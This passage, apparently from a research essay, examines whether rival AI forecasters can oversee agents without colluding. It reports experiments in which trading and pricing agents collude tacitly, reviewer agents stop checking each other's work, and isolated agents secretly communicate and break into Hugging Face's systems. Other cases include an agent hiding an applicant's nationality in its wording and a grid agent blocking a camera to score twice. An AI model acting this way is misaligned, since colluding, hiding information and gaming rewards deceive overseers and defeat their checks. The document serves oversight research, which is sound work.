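Plan A again has a 50 percent chance of success and Plan B 25 percent, and the engineer follows the optimistic rule. Suppose both forecasters put Plan A at 20 percent and forecast Plan B honestly. Plan B now looks better, so the engineer approves it. Each forecaster scores 0, the same as if both had been honest, and their forecasts for Plan A are never tested.

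Either forecaster could raise its score by reporting honestly. If one honestly reports 50 percent for Plan A, the engineer approves that plan, and that forecaster gains 0.223 while its rival loses the same amount. The joint lie is therefore not an equilibrium between forecasters that maximize only their own scores, which agrees with Hudson's main theorem.

Zero-sum scoring also removes the most obvious reason to collude. If the company scored each forecaster on its own accuracy, the joint lie would raise both expected scores from −0.693 to −0.562. Under zero-sum scoring, the scores always add up to zero, so lying together can't raise the combined score. In a larger group, the other forecasters also can't expect to gain collectively at an honest member's expense, as long as everyone knows the real probabilities. The honest forecaster is at least as accurate as any rival, so its expected score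 is never below zero, and the others' combined expected score is never above zero.

But the theorem doesn't cover forecasters with goals besides a good score. Suppose Plan B's approval is worth as much to each of them as 0.05 points of score, perhaps because training left both with a goal that Plan B serves.

| Reports on Plan A | Plan approved | First forecaster's total | Second forecaster's total |
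|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first understates it | A | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both understate it | B | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both forecasters now prefer the joint lie to joint honesty, but each would gain by telling the truth while the other lies. In this prisoner's dilemma, game theorists would expect self-interested forecasters who decide only once to both tell the truth. If the stake were worth more than 0.223, neither would gain by telling the truth while the other lied, and both could keep lying without any agreement.

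A forecaster acting alone could also get Plan B approved by putting that plan's chance at 51 percent, but this would lower its score by 0.141, which outweighs a stake of 0.05. Coordination is dangerous because it lets two forecasters get the plan approved without lowering their scores.

The penalty for lying together also shrinks when the plans' real chances are close. If Plan B's real chance were 45 percent, both forecasters could put Plan A at 44 percent, and one who told the truth instead would gain only 0.007. The company would also lose less, only five percentage points.

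### How repetition changes the incentives

Forecasters that meet again can punish a rival for breaking ranks. Suppose each goes along with the lie until the other is honest about Plan A, and is honest itself from then on. Let *v* be the value of the stake in each decision and δ the chance that another decision of the same kind follows. Staying with the lie is then worthwhile if

$$\frac{v}{1-\delta} \geq 0.223$$

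The left side is what a forecaster expects from this decision and all later ones. With a stake of 0.05, the forecasters can keep up the lie if the chance of another decision is at least 78 percent. An overseer who approves thousands of steps in training is in a much worse position, because if the chance of another decision is 99.9 percent, a stake of about 0.0002 is enough to sustain the lie.

Repetition makes lasting collusion possible but not certain, because honesty in every decision is still an equilibrium. If everyone knows which decision is the last, nothing deters a forecaster from abandoning the collusion there. The forecasters can foresee this, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters them in the decision before, and so on back to the first.

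To punish a betrayal, the forecasters must also know who committed it. If there are only two, the approval of Plan A is enough to tell them. If there are ten, the approval shows that someone betrayed the others, but the others can't tell who unless the engineer publishes the forecasts.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 against the common assumption that very capable AI systems would inevitably collude. He restates the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He claims that developers can arrange some groups of systems so that collusion fails, and points out that finding a different group that would collude doesn't refute this. The arrangement should follow the right-hand column of the table.

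| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the group | Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part |
| Defectors | Part of the group is enough | One defector spoils the plan |
| Similarity | The systems share a history and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information passes through a few narrow channels |
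| Repetition | They meet often and see one another's actions | Each decision stands alone and they see little |
| Knowledge | All of them know these circumstances | They lack this knowledge |

Drexler thinks developers would want most of the right-hand column anyway, because using different systems produces better alternatives, using different critics catches more mistakes, and a fixed model that keeps no memory between questions gives more stable results.

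The engineer's decision rule determines how much one honest forecaster can disrupt the collusion. Under the optimistic rule, a single honest forecaster is enough to get Plan A approved, so all of them have to lie to block it. If she averages three forecasts, two liars are enough. They can each put Plan A at 10 percent while the third reports 50, which gives an average of about 23 percent, just below Plan B.

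In response to Drexler's argument, a commenter pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a bigger circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough people for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder. Both can be right, since a coup needs only part of the circle, and this may settle the disagreement.

Drexler would count several copies of one model as a single source of information, so Hudson's preferred pair, two versions of the same model, is a poor choice for preventing collusion.

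### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, answered with a thought experiment about twenty systems much cleverer than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He considers it hubris to think people could design circumstances in which such systems fail to cooperate. The systems wouldn't need to exchange messages, because each could work out how the others would probably reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People couldn't join the arrangement because they can't predict the systems' reasoning well enough.

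Drexler objected that this assumes systems with goals of their own. He regards intelligence as a capacity to perform tasks, and cites language models as systems that know a great deal without necessarily pursuing anything. He thought critics would need something close to a theorem to dismiss a promising approach. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would find one, because some possible group of very capable systems would certainly fail to cooperate. He thought the relevant question was which systems training can produce. He accepted that weaker systems might not cooperate, but doubted that people could do enough with them before stronger ones arrived. Drexler suggested using them for engineering design, planning and security testing.

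Much of the dispute is about whether the systems' goals are truly opposed. Yudkowsky conceded that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thought developers were far from being able to create such a pair. One participant argued that any two systems with far-reaching goals are rivals, since only one can ultimately succeed. Another answered that both would still rather agree to a coin toss over which one succeeds than let people switch them off.

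The company's forecasters are in a similar position. Under zero-sum scoring, one forecaster's gain is the other's loss, but both may still have a common aim, such as getting Plan B adopted or keeping the engineer reliant on them. Drexler's conditions make it harder for them to act on such an aim, and the conditions seem sound for forecasters of roughly today's ability. Yudkowsky's reply is stronger for systems that can predict one another much better than the engineer can predict them.

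He also raised a drawback of using AI systems to watch each other. They have to be good at reasoning about minds and deception, whereas a single system working on a technical problem may not need to think about minds at all. By his description, a forecaster that only studies pipes is safer than one that looks for lies in its rival's forecasts.

### Whether training would remove collusion

A commenter on Hudson's proposal made a more practical argument against collusion, which is that forecasters can't collude for long during training if the training works. Whenever the forecasters lie together, one of them could gain 0.223 in score by breaking ranks, and training strengthens whatever earns a higher score. Collusion could then occur only rarely, or in a burst that training soon ends. To keep colluding, a model would have to interfere with its own training or avoid trying the behaviour that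 training would reward.

This is a good reason to doubt that forecasters would collude openly throughout training, but it has exceptions. Training usually proceeds by small adjustments, which do not break the joint lie. Raising the forecast for Plan A from 20 to 21 percent does not help a forecaster, because the engineer still approves Plan B. The forecaster gains only if it happens to try a figure above 25 percent, or if the overseer chooses at random often enough to test the lie.

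Training also can't correct behaviour that appears only after training ends, or only in decisions unlike those used in training. Training rewards may themselves teach systems to coordinate, as they did in several experiments.

### Trading agents that learned to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market with several speculators who know what an asset is worth. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all these orders. The speculators earn more if they all hold back, because aggressive trading moves the price towards the asset's value and shrinks their profits. When they hold back, the price reveals less about that value.

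Each speculator was a simple learning algorithm that estimated how valuable each action is in each situation. After every trade it revised the estimate for the action it had just taken:

$$\text{new estimate} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{old estimate} + \alpha\,(\text{profit} + \rho\times\text{best estimate for the next situation})$$

Here α controls how quickly the algorithm forgets earlier results, and ρ is the weight it gives to the future. The algorithms couldn't send messages and remembered only the previous period's price and asset value.

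The trading algorithms still learned to collude. Across 1,000 simulations with little random trading, their profits averaged about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the perfect-cartel level, or roughly 10 percent above the competitive level. Their learned strategies deterred deviation through retaliation. When the price moved unexpectedly, all the algorithms traded aggressively for about two periods, which lowered everyone's profits, and then returned to restrained trading.

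In theory, threats stop working when there is a lot of random trading, because nobody can tell a rival's aggression from noise. In the simulations, the threats did disappear, but the extra profits remained. Dou and colleagues trace them to a flaw in how the algorithms learn. If a bold trade does badly by chance, the algorithm underestimates its value and stops using it, so the estimate is never corrected. If a bold trade does well by chance, the algorithm repeats it until the estimate comes back down. Bold trades have the most variable results, so the algorithms gradually abandoned them, and more noise strengthened the effect.

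Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says that the algorithms had no agreement or intent. A price that doesn't reflect what traders know is equally unhelpful to the engineer whatever the cause is called. But the objection does affect the remedy, because when systems hold back through a shared learning flaw, there is no agreement to expose.

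This experiment is the closest of those on collusion to a prediction market, because its traders have information that the price should reflect. Forecasters trained on a few noisy outcomes might similarly learn to avoid bold forecasts, and the engineer would see only that they agreed. The main difference is that the speculators took their extra profits from other traders, while forecasters under zero-sum scoring have no outsiders to profit from. In a subsidised market, however, traders can profit from the subsidy.

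All the speculators also used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier, though Dou and colleagues don't consider it essential. In an extension where the algorithms could choose how sophisticated to be, they tended to settle on the less advanced versions, even though any one could have earned more by upgrading alone. More capable learners may also collude. Goldstein (2026) describes a later study in which trading agents that plan ahead learned to inflate prices together and then sell together.

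### Language models as sellers

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, used language models instead of simple algorithms. Over 30 rounds, five sellers who valued each lot of metal at $80 traded with five buyers who valued it at $100. The competitive price was $90. In some sessions the sellers could message each other. In others, the researchers told the sellers that an overseer was reading the messages, or added a message from a chief executive threatening to decommission any seller whose profit margins were too low.

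| Condition for GPT-4.1 sellers | Average trade price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Another model read the sellers' private reasoning and found many more attempts to coordinate when sellers could exchange messages. It is less clear that these attempts helped them, because the price difference between sessions with and without messages was within the margin of error. Sellers who could exchange messages earned less on average, though profits also varied widely.

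The effect of pressure is much clearer. An overseer lowered the average price by about $4 when the sellers were under no pressure, and by only 10 cents when they were. Telling forecasters that the engineer is watching may not outweigh a strong incentive to mislead her.

The results from mixing models mildly support Drexler's advice about diversity. Groups of GPT-4.1 sellers averaged $91.44, groups of Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers $88.63, and mixed groups $89.37, but these ranges overlap too. The sellers differ from rival forecasters because they can all benefit from a high price, and no later outcome shows whether a price was honest. They are more like forecasters that all have a stake in the same plan.

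*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, set prices for competing firms in a repeated game. Each firm's sales depended on its own price and its rivals'. The copies tended towards tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement, even when instructed not to collude. The researchers could also steer the model towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model that read its reasoning couldn't detect the difference.

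The paper concludes that regulators should certify such agents by watching how they behave in realistic situations. Critics could reply that a small, repeated game strongly encourages collusion, while real markets have changing demand and unfamiliar competitors. The paper answers that real markets also have stable competitors and predictable seasons, which make collusion easier. It remains unclear whether pricing agents would collude in real markets, and even less clear whether forecasters would, since their scores depend on the truth. The result on written reasoning still matters to any overseer who hopes to catch collusion by reading what the forecasters write.

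### Reviewers that stopped checking

Collusion can also develop between systems meant to check each other. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that worked together over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents completed a task and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rule was to accept work only after receiving the complete work log. The agents could exchange only about 1,000 characters, and a log usually ran to at least 3,000, so they should have rejected everything.

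At first the agents followed the rule and rejected work that came without the log. But the feedback after each episode depended on whether the other agent's work was correct, which it was 87 percent of the time, so an agent that followed the rule was usually told that its verdict was wrong. It wrote itself a note about relaxing the rule, began to accept work without the log, and was then told that it was right. Before any extra training, both agents improperly accepted each other's work in 65.0 percent of episodes.

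A penalty for accepting bad work doesn't easily fix this. Suppose a reviewer earns 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty λ for accepting bad work. If the other agent is right with probability *p*, rejecting unseen work pays better only when

$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The penalty has to exceed about 11 points at 87 percent and 36 points at 95 percent. The temptation to stop checking grows as the agents get better at their tasks.

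Luo and colleagues instead rewarded reviewers for following the evidence. A reviewer that had the log gained 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. A reviewer without the log lost 1 point for accepting the work and got 0 for rejecting it, whether or not the work was correct. They trained the model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 192 interactions of six episodes each, and separately rewarded it for doing its own tasks well.

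After training, the rate of collusion on new sequences of tasks fell from 65.0 to 1.0 percent. Task success hardly changed (87.0 percent before and 86.5 after), and when a complete log arrived, the agents accepted the work about as often as before. A trained agent also resisted an untrained partner, though the partner didn't improve. The trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent for an untrained agent in the same position.

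This shows that training can remove a learned habit of collusion, at least where software can check whether the evidence arrived. The agents had no hidden goal, and the game rewarded them jointly, whereas rival forecasters gain from each other's mistakes. The study is more relevant when forecasters review one another's work. If most forecasts turn out well, a reviewer judged only by outcomes may learn to approve them without reading them. An engineer could instead reward the reviewer for checking that the records behind a forecast had arrived.

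### Questioning forecasters separately

Police question suspects in separate rooms so they can't match their stories. Computer scientists have studied the same idea since the late 1980s in multi-prover interactive proofs, in which a judge asks two or more provers related questions. The provers can't communicate, and none of them knows what the others were asked. As far as anyone knows, this lets a judge check answers to harder problems than questioning a single prover would.

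The engineer could ask one forecaster for its whole argument about Plan A and ask the other about randomly chosen details, such as how quickly the contractor worked last year. Suppose the forecasters have agreed on a lie but would contradict each other on a quarter of the details. Ten random questions would then expose a contradiction 94 percent of the time.

The provers in such a proof can't prepare a complete set of answers that would pass every check on a false mathematical claim, because none exists, but a false forecast can be perfectly consistent. Two copies of one model might also give the same false details without any contact, because they reason alike. Honest forecasters disagree about uncertain quantities, so the engineer has to allow some differences, and small lies can go undetected. Separate questions are therefore most useful for details that she can look up.

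### Limiting communication and memory

Without memory, a forecaster can't punish a rival for an earlier betrayal. The engineer can start a fresh copy of each model for every decision and give it only the records it needs. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same reviewing game, in which restricting the agents' history reduced collusion. They object that agents need memory for long tasks, but a forecaster that answers one question at a time needs it less.

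The limit has to be strict, since the trading algorithms kept up their threats even when they remembered only one period. It also works better when imposed from the start than after agents have learned to collude. Luo and colleagues report that, in another recent study, agents that had learned to collude kept accepting unchecked work even after researchers removed the incentive and replaced their partner.

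Blocking communication can be hard. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages and together broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and concluded that the agents were trying to pass tasks that had no solution. Forecasters that can only read supplied documents and return a number have far fewer opportunities to communicate than agents with software tools, but with this restriction the engineer would have to postpone or give up debate and shared deliberation.

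### Rewarding forecasters that expose a rival

Zero-sum scoring already gives a forecaster 0.223 points for exposing the joint lie about Plan A, and the company can increase that reward. If exposing the lie earned a full point, forecasters with a stake of 0.05 could sustain it only if the chance of another decision were at least 95 percent, up from 78 percent. Luo and colleagues describe related work on rewarding reports of collusion and penalising the systems involved.

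The extra reward should come out of the exposed forecaster's score. If the company paid it from its own funds, the pair could again increase their combined winnings, this time by staging a betrayal. The engineer should reward only claims she can check, to discourage false accusations.

Rewards don't help if every forecaster's stake is larger than the reward, and they can't fix a shared learning flaw, since no forecaster knows it has anything to report. Adding one forecaster from a developer with no interest in either plan may help more, because under the optimistic rule that forecaster can get Plan A approved even if all the others lie.

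### Testing whether a group acts as one agent

An overseer could also look for coordination in the forecasters' joint behaviour. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as a single agent if one can correctly predict its behaviour by assuming that it rationally pursues one goal. They start with a detailed causal model in which each member makes its own decisions, then check whether a simpler model with one decision-maker and one goal still predicts correctly when somebody changes the circumstances.

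One common design for learning systems combines an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward each action will bring. Neither part tries to maximise the real reward, but together they behave like an agent that does. Inspecting each part separately could therefore miss the goal of the whole system.

The definition needs a safeguard, because anything counts as rational if its supposed goal is equally satisfied by every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish the cases in which the agent's behaviour changes with its circumstances. The result can also depend on what the tester means by "rational". Some groups don't count as one agent when the standard is that each member makes its best reply to the others, but do under another standard. The choice of standard may matter especially for copies of one model, which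 can take into account that they will all decide alike.

The engineer could apply this idea when she swaps the suppliers' names to look for a hidden motive. If both forecasts change with the supplier's name while the pipes stay the same, a shared goal of helping one supplier predicts the forecasts better than a goal of accuracy does. Two honest forecasters with the same information also behave like a single agent whose goal is accuracy, so finding that the pair acts as one agent would not be enough to show a hidden motive. The engineer would need many varied decisions to tell these goals apart, and if the forecasters coordinated only on one rare, important choice, she would have almost nothing to compare.

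## Whether an accurate forecast answers the overseer's question

Accurate forecasts can lead an overseer to approve the wrong action if they predict something other than what the overseer cares about. This can happen even when the forecasters pass every test for collusion, have no stake in the decision, make independent errors, and report their true estimates.

Farquhar and colleagues describe how this could happen in their loan task, where an agent rewrites an application to leave out the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text. An overseer who finds the texts hard to judge might open a prediction market on the reward each one will lead to. Traders could notice that the agent has encoded the nationality in its wording. Nationality determines the right answer in the researchers' data, so the traders would correctly predict a high reward, and they would have no reason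 to mention the code. The overseer would then approve the text without noticing the hidden nationality.

The agent earns 1 point for a correct decision and loses 1 for a wrong one. Cash flow alone gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, so a text without the code is worth at most 0.4 points on average. A text with a code that the agent can read perfectly is worth 1. Accurate forecasts would therefore favour the code by 0.6 points.

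Competition makes this worse. Suppose the code makes the decision correct 99 percent of the time. Under zero-sum log scoring, a forecaster that ignored the code and answered 70 percent would finish, on average, 0.309 points behind an accurate rival.

The water company runs the same risk if it asks about meter readings. When an agent proposes moving the meters away from the worst pipes, honest forecasters will say the readings will probably fall below the limit.

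### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table shows each one applied to the chief engineer.

| Source of the approval | What the engineer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Her prediction, if she finished the job | Asks whether the step would help her complete the plan herself | Rules out steps that only a more capable agent could build on |
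| Her prediction, if the agent finished it | Judges how useful the step is without seeing what the agent does next | Misses good steps that she can't understand |
| A stronger predictor | Asks AI forecasters, a market or a research team | The predictor may favour a trick that she doesn't see |
| The result of finishing the job herself | Completes the plan in a simulator or in reality | The agent may nudge her into completing a trick unawares |
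| The simulated result of the agent finishing it | Lets the agent complete the plan in a simulator | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulator |
| The real result | Waits to see what the agent achieves | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that approval based on the engineer's own prediction of how useful a step will be to the agent is the right choice in many cases, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments. They based the ranking mostly on reasoning and left testing it in realistic settings to later work.

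Using rival forecasters means delegating approval to a stronger predictor, which ranks in the middle of the six methods for safety. An agent trained on the overseer's own judgement learns only plans that make sense to the overseer, but under delegation it learns plans that make sense to the predictor, which may fully understand a trick. Waiting for the measured result is the least safe of the six methods, and a forecaster that predicted that result without error would on average give the same approval.

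### When approval came from another model's results

Even under MONA, the agent in the loan task learned to encode nationality in its tone when its approval depended on the decisions of a frozen model, which was no longer being trained. This approval removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its later self, but the agent still had an incentive to coordinate with the frozen model, whose decisions followed the tone. Swapping only the applicant's nationality changed the agent's loan decisions.

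Nobody had trained the frozen model to look for nationality, and it had no incentive to use it. A forecaster that accurately predicted the frozen model's results would have led to much the same approval, so the experiment is also a reason to be cautious about honest forecasts.

In a related test, the researchers gave the frozen model texts from an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Early in training, the frozen model used the texts nearly as well as the agent did. Later, the agent used them much better than the frozen model, which suggests it had developed a code that was harder for other readers to follow. Forecasters might therefore spot an early, crude code but miss a later one.

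*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from learned predictors in another of the original settings, a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees this, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. In the original data, ordinary reinforcement learning led to this trick 91.5 percent of the time. With exact approval, the agent never used the trick and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced exact approval with two simple classifiers, one estimating how likely a step was to lead to intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to lead to the trick. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

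This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The classifiers also learned to recognise a trick that the researcher already knew about.

Farquhar and colleagues had earlier added random noise to exact approval in the same grid. The agent did the intended task less consistently, but it could still do well without cheating if given a suitable planning horizon. Random mistakes in a forecast may therefore do less harm than an accurate forecast of the wrong quantity.

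### Scoring forecasters without passing results to the agent

Judging which forecaster was right requires outcomes, but approval is safer when it doesn't depend on them. Farquhar and colleagues accept markets and forecasting tournaments as sources of approval. They mainly warn against using the actual outcome of the agent's action.

The engineer can resolve part of this conflict by rewarding the agent today and scoring the forecasters in year five, so that no later reading changes what the agent earned. But if the company then trains the forecasters on those readings and consults them about its next agent, the readings indirectly affect how the engineer rewards that agent. Suppose an early agent happens to move some meters and the readings fall. The forecasters learn that moving meters predicts low readings, and the engineer approves the next proposal to move them.

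Training forecasters only on past questions, or on separate ones such as elections and other companies' projects, prevents that, because the agent can't affect their scores. It can also make forecasters more accurate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* credits Turtel and colleagues' 2025 work with narrowing the gap between models and superforecasters by training models on resolved Polymarket questions.

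A model may already have read the answers to past questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov avoided this by using only questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, but this is harder with five-year forecasts. For a fair test, the training data has to end before the five years begin, and a model that old would be much weaker than the one the engineer wants to use.

Training the forecasters on separate questions keeps the agent's results out of their scores, but it doesn't change what the engineer asks. A forecaster that has learned from thousands of other cases how rewards work may recognise a new trick at once and correctly predict that it will be rewarded, so the engineer still has to ask about the right thing.

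### Questions that nobody can settle in time

Some questions never resolve. If the company relines the mains, nobody will observe what would have happened otherwise. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, point out that even a correct conditional forecast may not show what an action causes. A market might correctly predict higher mortality with a health programme than without it because governments introduce such programmes when mortality is high.

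The same thing can happen with pipes. Suppose relining raises the chance of success from 20 to 50 percent in districts with badly corroded mains, and from 70 to 90 percent everywhere else. The engineer inspects each district and relines only the corroded ones. Forecasters who haven't seen the inspection will correctly predict a 50 percent chance of success if she relines a district and 70 percent if she doesn't. Relining then looks harmful, although it helps in every district. The engineer can avoid this by giving the forecasters all the information her decision will depend on, or by deciding at random whether to reline some districts.

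Zero-sum scoring also gives forecasters only a weak incentive to describe rejected plans honestly. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes having a language model settle questions that have no observable outcome by judging evidence that participants submit. Forecasters in such a market are predicting the model's verdict, so the engineer would again depend on how well a judge can weigh evidence about year five.

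### Using the last forecast as the answer

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that needs no outcome and no judge. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and each give one probability. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast, *r*, then stands in for the outcome. A forecaster that moved the prediction from *p* to *q* earns

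$$r \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A forecaster who moves the prediction from 50 to 60 percent earns 0.061 if the last forecast is 70 percent, and loses 0.061 if it is 40 percent. The final *k* forecasters get a flat fee instead. The company could use this market for the plans it rejects and the one it approves, and could pay the forecasters within a day.

The flat fee is there because a forecaster could otherwise profit by misleading the next one. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, a forecaster believes the chance is 49 percent, and the next forecaster, which knows almost nothing, provides the reference forecast. On a plain accuracy score, an honest report earns −0.693. If the first forecaster instead claims 99 percent and the next believes it, the two agree on a near certainty and the first earns −0.055.

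With the fee, at least *k* more forecasters come between each paid forecaster and the answer that determines its pay, and their private evidence gradually outweighs a lie. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough. If each forecaster's evidence points the right way 70 percent of the time, 45 later forecasters guarantee that a lie leaves the expected final forecast within one percentage point of the liar's true belief. If the evidence is right 90 percent of the time, 11 are enough. These are worst-case figures, so fewer might be enough.

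Honest reporting is provably an equilibrium if *k* is large enough. The proof assumes that the forecasters start from the same probabilities and reason perfectly, and that one forecaster's evidence gives no information about another's once the true answer is known.

### How shared errors and collusion defeat it

Shared errors violate that last assumption. Suppose every forecaster has read the same flawed trade report and puts the lining's chance of lasting at 90 percent, when the true chance is 50 percent. One forecaster notices the mistake and moves the prediction to 50 percent. In an ordinary market, which pays according to whether the lining lasts, it can expect to earn 0.511. In a self-resolving market, it loses 0.368 if the later forecasters return to 90 percent. To avoid a loss, it has to persuade the last forecaster to predict about 73 percent or less. Adding many copies of one model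 doesn't help, because they bring hardly any independent evidence.

Collusion is also easier to sustain in a self-resolving market than under zero-sum scoring. If all the forecasters falsely put Plan A at 20 percent instead of 50, zero-sum scoring gives a forecaster that reports 50 percent an expected gain of 0.223. In a self-resolving market, a forecaster that moves the prediction back to 50 percent loses 0.193 if the last forecast is still 20, and the next forecaster earns 0.193 by returning it to 20.

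Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the market has equilibria in which everyone repeats the same forecast whatever they know. All but the first forecaster would then score zero, which is less than they could expect from honesty, so forecasters that cared only about their scores would have a reason to avoid these equilibria. Forecasters with a stake in Plan B might accept the lower score. A variant that scores each forecaster against the forecast a fixed, even number of places later is even more vulnerable to coordination, since forecasters that alternated between 0 and 100 percent would each get an infinite score.

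One suggested remedy is to put *k* trusted forecasters at the end. The engineer could recruit human experts for this role on a random sample of questions, without telling the AI forecasters which questions are in the sample. The experts' judgement would then limit how well she is protected.

There is little evidence on how well such schemes work in practice. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the results for related mechanisms as mixed and call for tests of their own mechanism. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which correctly predicted 75 percent of the results. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected payment based on real results, so the market doesn't show that they would have been as accurate without that expectation.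 The review also objects that an ordinary market which pays out at its own final price is a bubble, because nothing outside the market gives its contracts a value.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a related method to language models. It scores an answer by how much it helps other models predict the remaining answers, and uses the scores to evaluate and train models without knowing the truth. An answer that contains a common mistake can also help predict answers that repeat it, so this method too depends on how independent the models' errors are.

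### Choosing what to forecast

Where outcomes are available, the engineer still has to decide which one to ask about. She could ask the forecasters to predict the measured result, her own judgement in year five, or concrete events whose importance she then weighs herself. The table compares relining the mains with moving the meters, using probabilities that are invented for the example and assumed to be correct.

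| What the forecasters predict | Relining | Moving the meters |
|---|---|---|
| Meter readings fall below the limit | 50% | 95% |
| The engineer thinks in year five that the plan worked | 50% | 80% |
| Less water leaks from the pipes than the limit allows | 50% | 10% |

A measured result is the easiest of the three to score and works well with zero-sum scoring and markets, but it is also the most dangerous when an agent can influence the measurement. In the grid world, for example, a forecaster asked about the reward would recommend blocking the camera, and its forecast would be accurate.

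The engineer's later judgement is better informed than her present one, because she will have seen some of the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of such hindsight with chatbots that advised shoppers. Only the chatbots could see every product's features. A language model played the shoppers during training. In one version the simulated shopper rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, and in the other it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the resolution it needed.

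The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. They scored buying a product without the required feature as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
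| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally at first, so their immediate ratings did not reveal the difference. The simulations did not have to be very accurate. In a separate test with simulated shoppers, the average value was 0.18 with a large model's simulated outcomes, 0.12 with a much smaller model's, and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

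Liang and colleagues say the improvement came about because the simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had told the shopper, so a false claim couldn't improve that outcome. The engineer could copy this by showing forecasters the actions in a plan but not the agent's arguments for them. Hiding the arguments wouldn't help in the loan task, where the text that carries the code is itself the action.

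Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight helps against false statements made in a single step but can reward tricks that take several steps, and they cite the frozen-model experiment as an example. The two results are compatible because the chatbot couldn't change the television after the sale, whereas an agent that moves meters changes what the engineer will see in year five. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) defines the evaluation error as how good an agent's behaviour looks to an evaluator who sees only part of it, minus how good it really is. For moving the meters, the error in the first table is 70 percentage points, and a forecaster that accurately predicts the engineer's later judgement gives her a forecast with the same error.

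A judgment made in hindsight may also come too early to account for a plan's later effects. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after a given number of steps shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but the rate can be slow. If a plan brings equal benefits every year and each year counts 10 percent less than the one before, 59 percent of the plan's value comes after year five.

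Asking about concrete events avoids some of these problems. An overseer in the loan task could ask whether the decision would change if the applicant had a different nationality. Forecasters that had detected the code would predict a change, and the overseer could check the same day by changing the nationality and rerunning the agent. The engineer could ask how much water will flow into each district at night, when customers use little, and how many meters the plan will move.

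The main weakness is that the overseer has to think of the right event in advance. If it doesn't occur to her to ask about the meters, honest forecasters may never mention them. Debate could help, because an opponent of the plan has a reason to bring up whatever she has missed. She also has to weigh the answers against one another, which becomes difficult when there are many.

Even questions that look concrete can be ambiguous. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excludes a market that depended on a ranking of AI models, because the leading rankings can disagree on the same day, so the result would depend on which one the operator chose. According to the paper, such problems should fade as markets adopt clearer rules. Until then, the engineer would have to specify which instrument, date and method will settle each question.

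Once an event affects approval, an agent also has a reason to influence how the company records it. Night-time flow is harder to fake than a customer's meter reading, but an agent with access to the valves could lower it for the week of the measurement. The engineer could instead ask the forecasters what inspectors will find when they dig up a few streets, which she will choose only after the work is finished.
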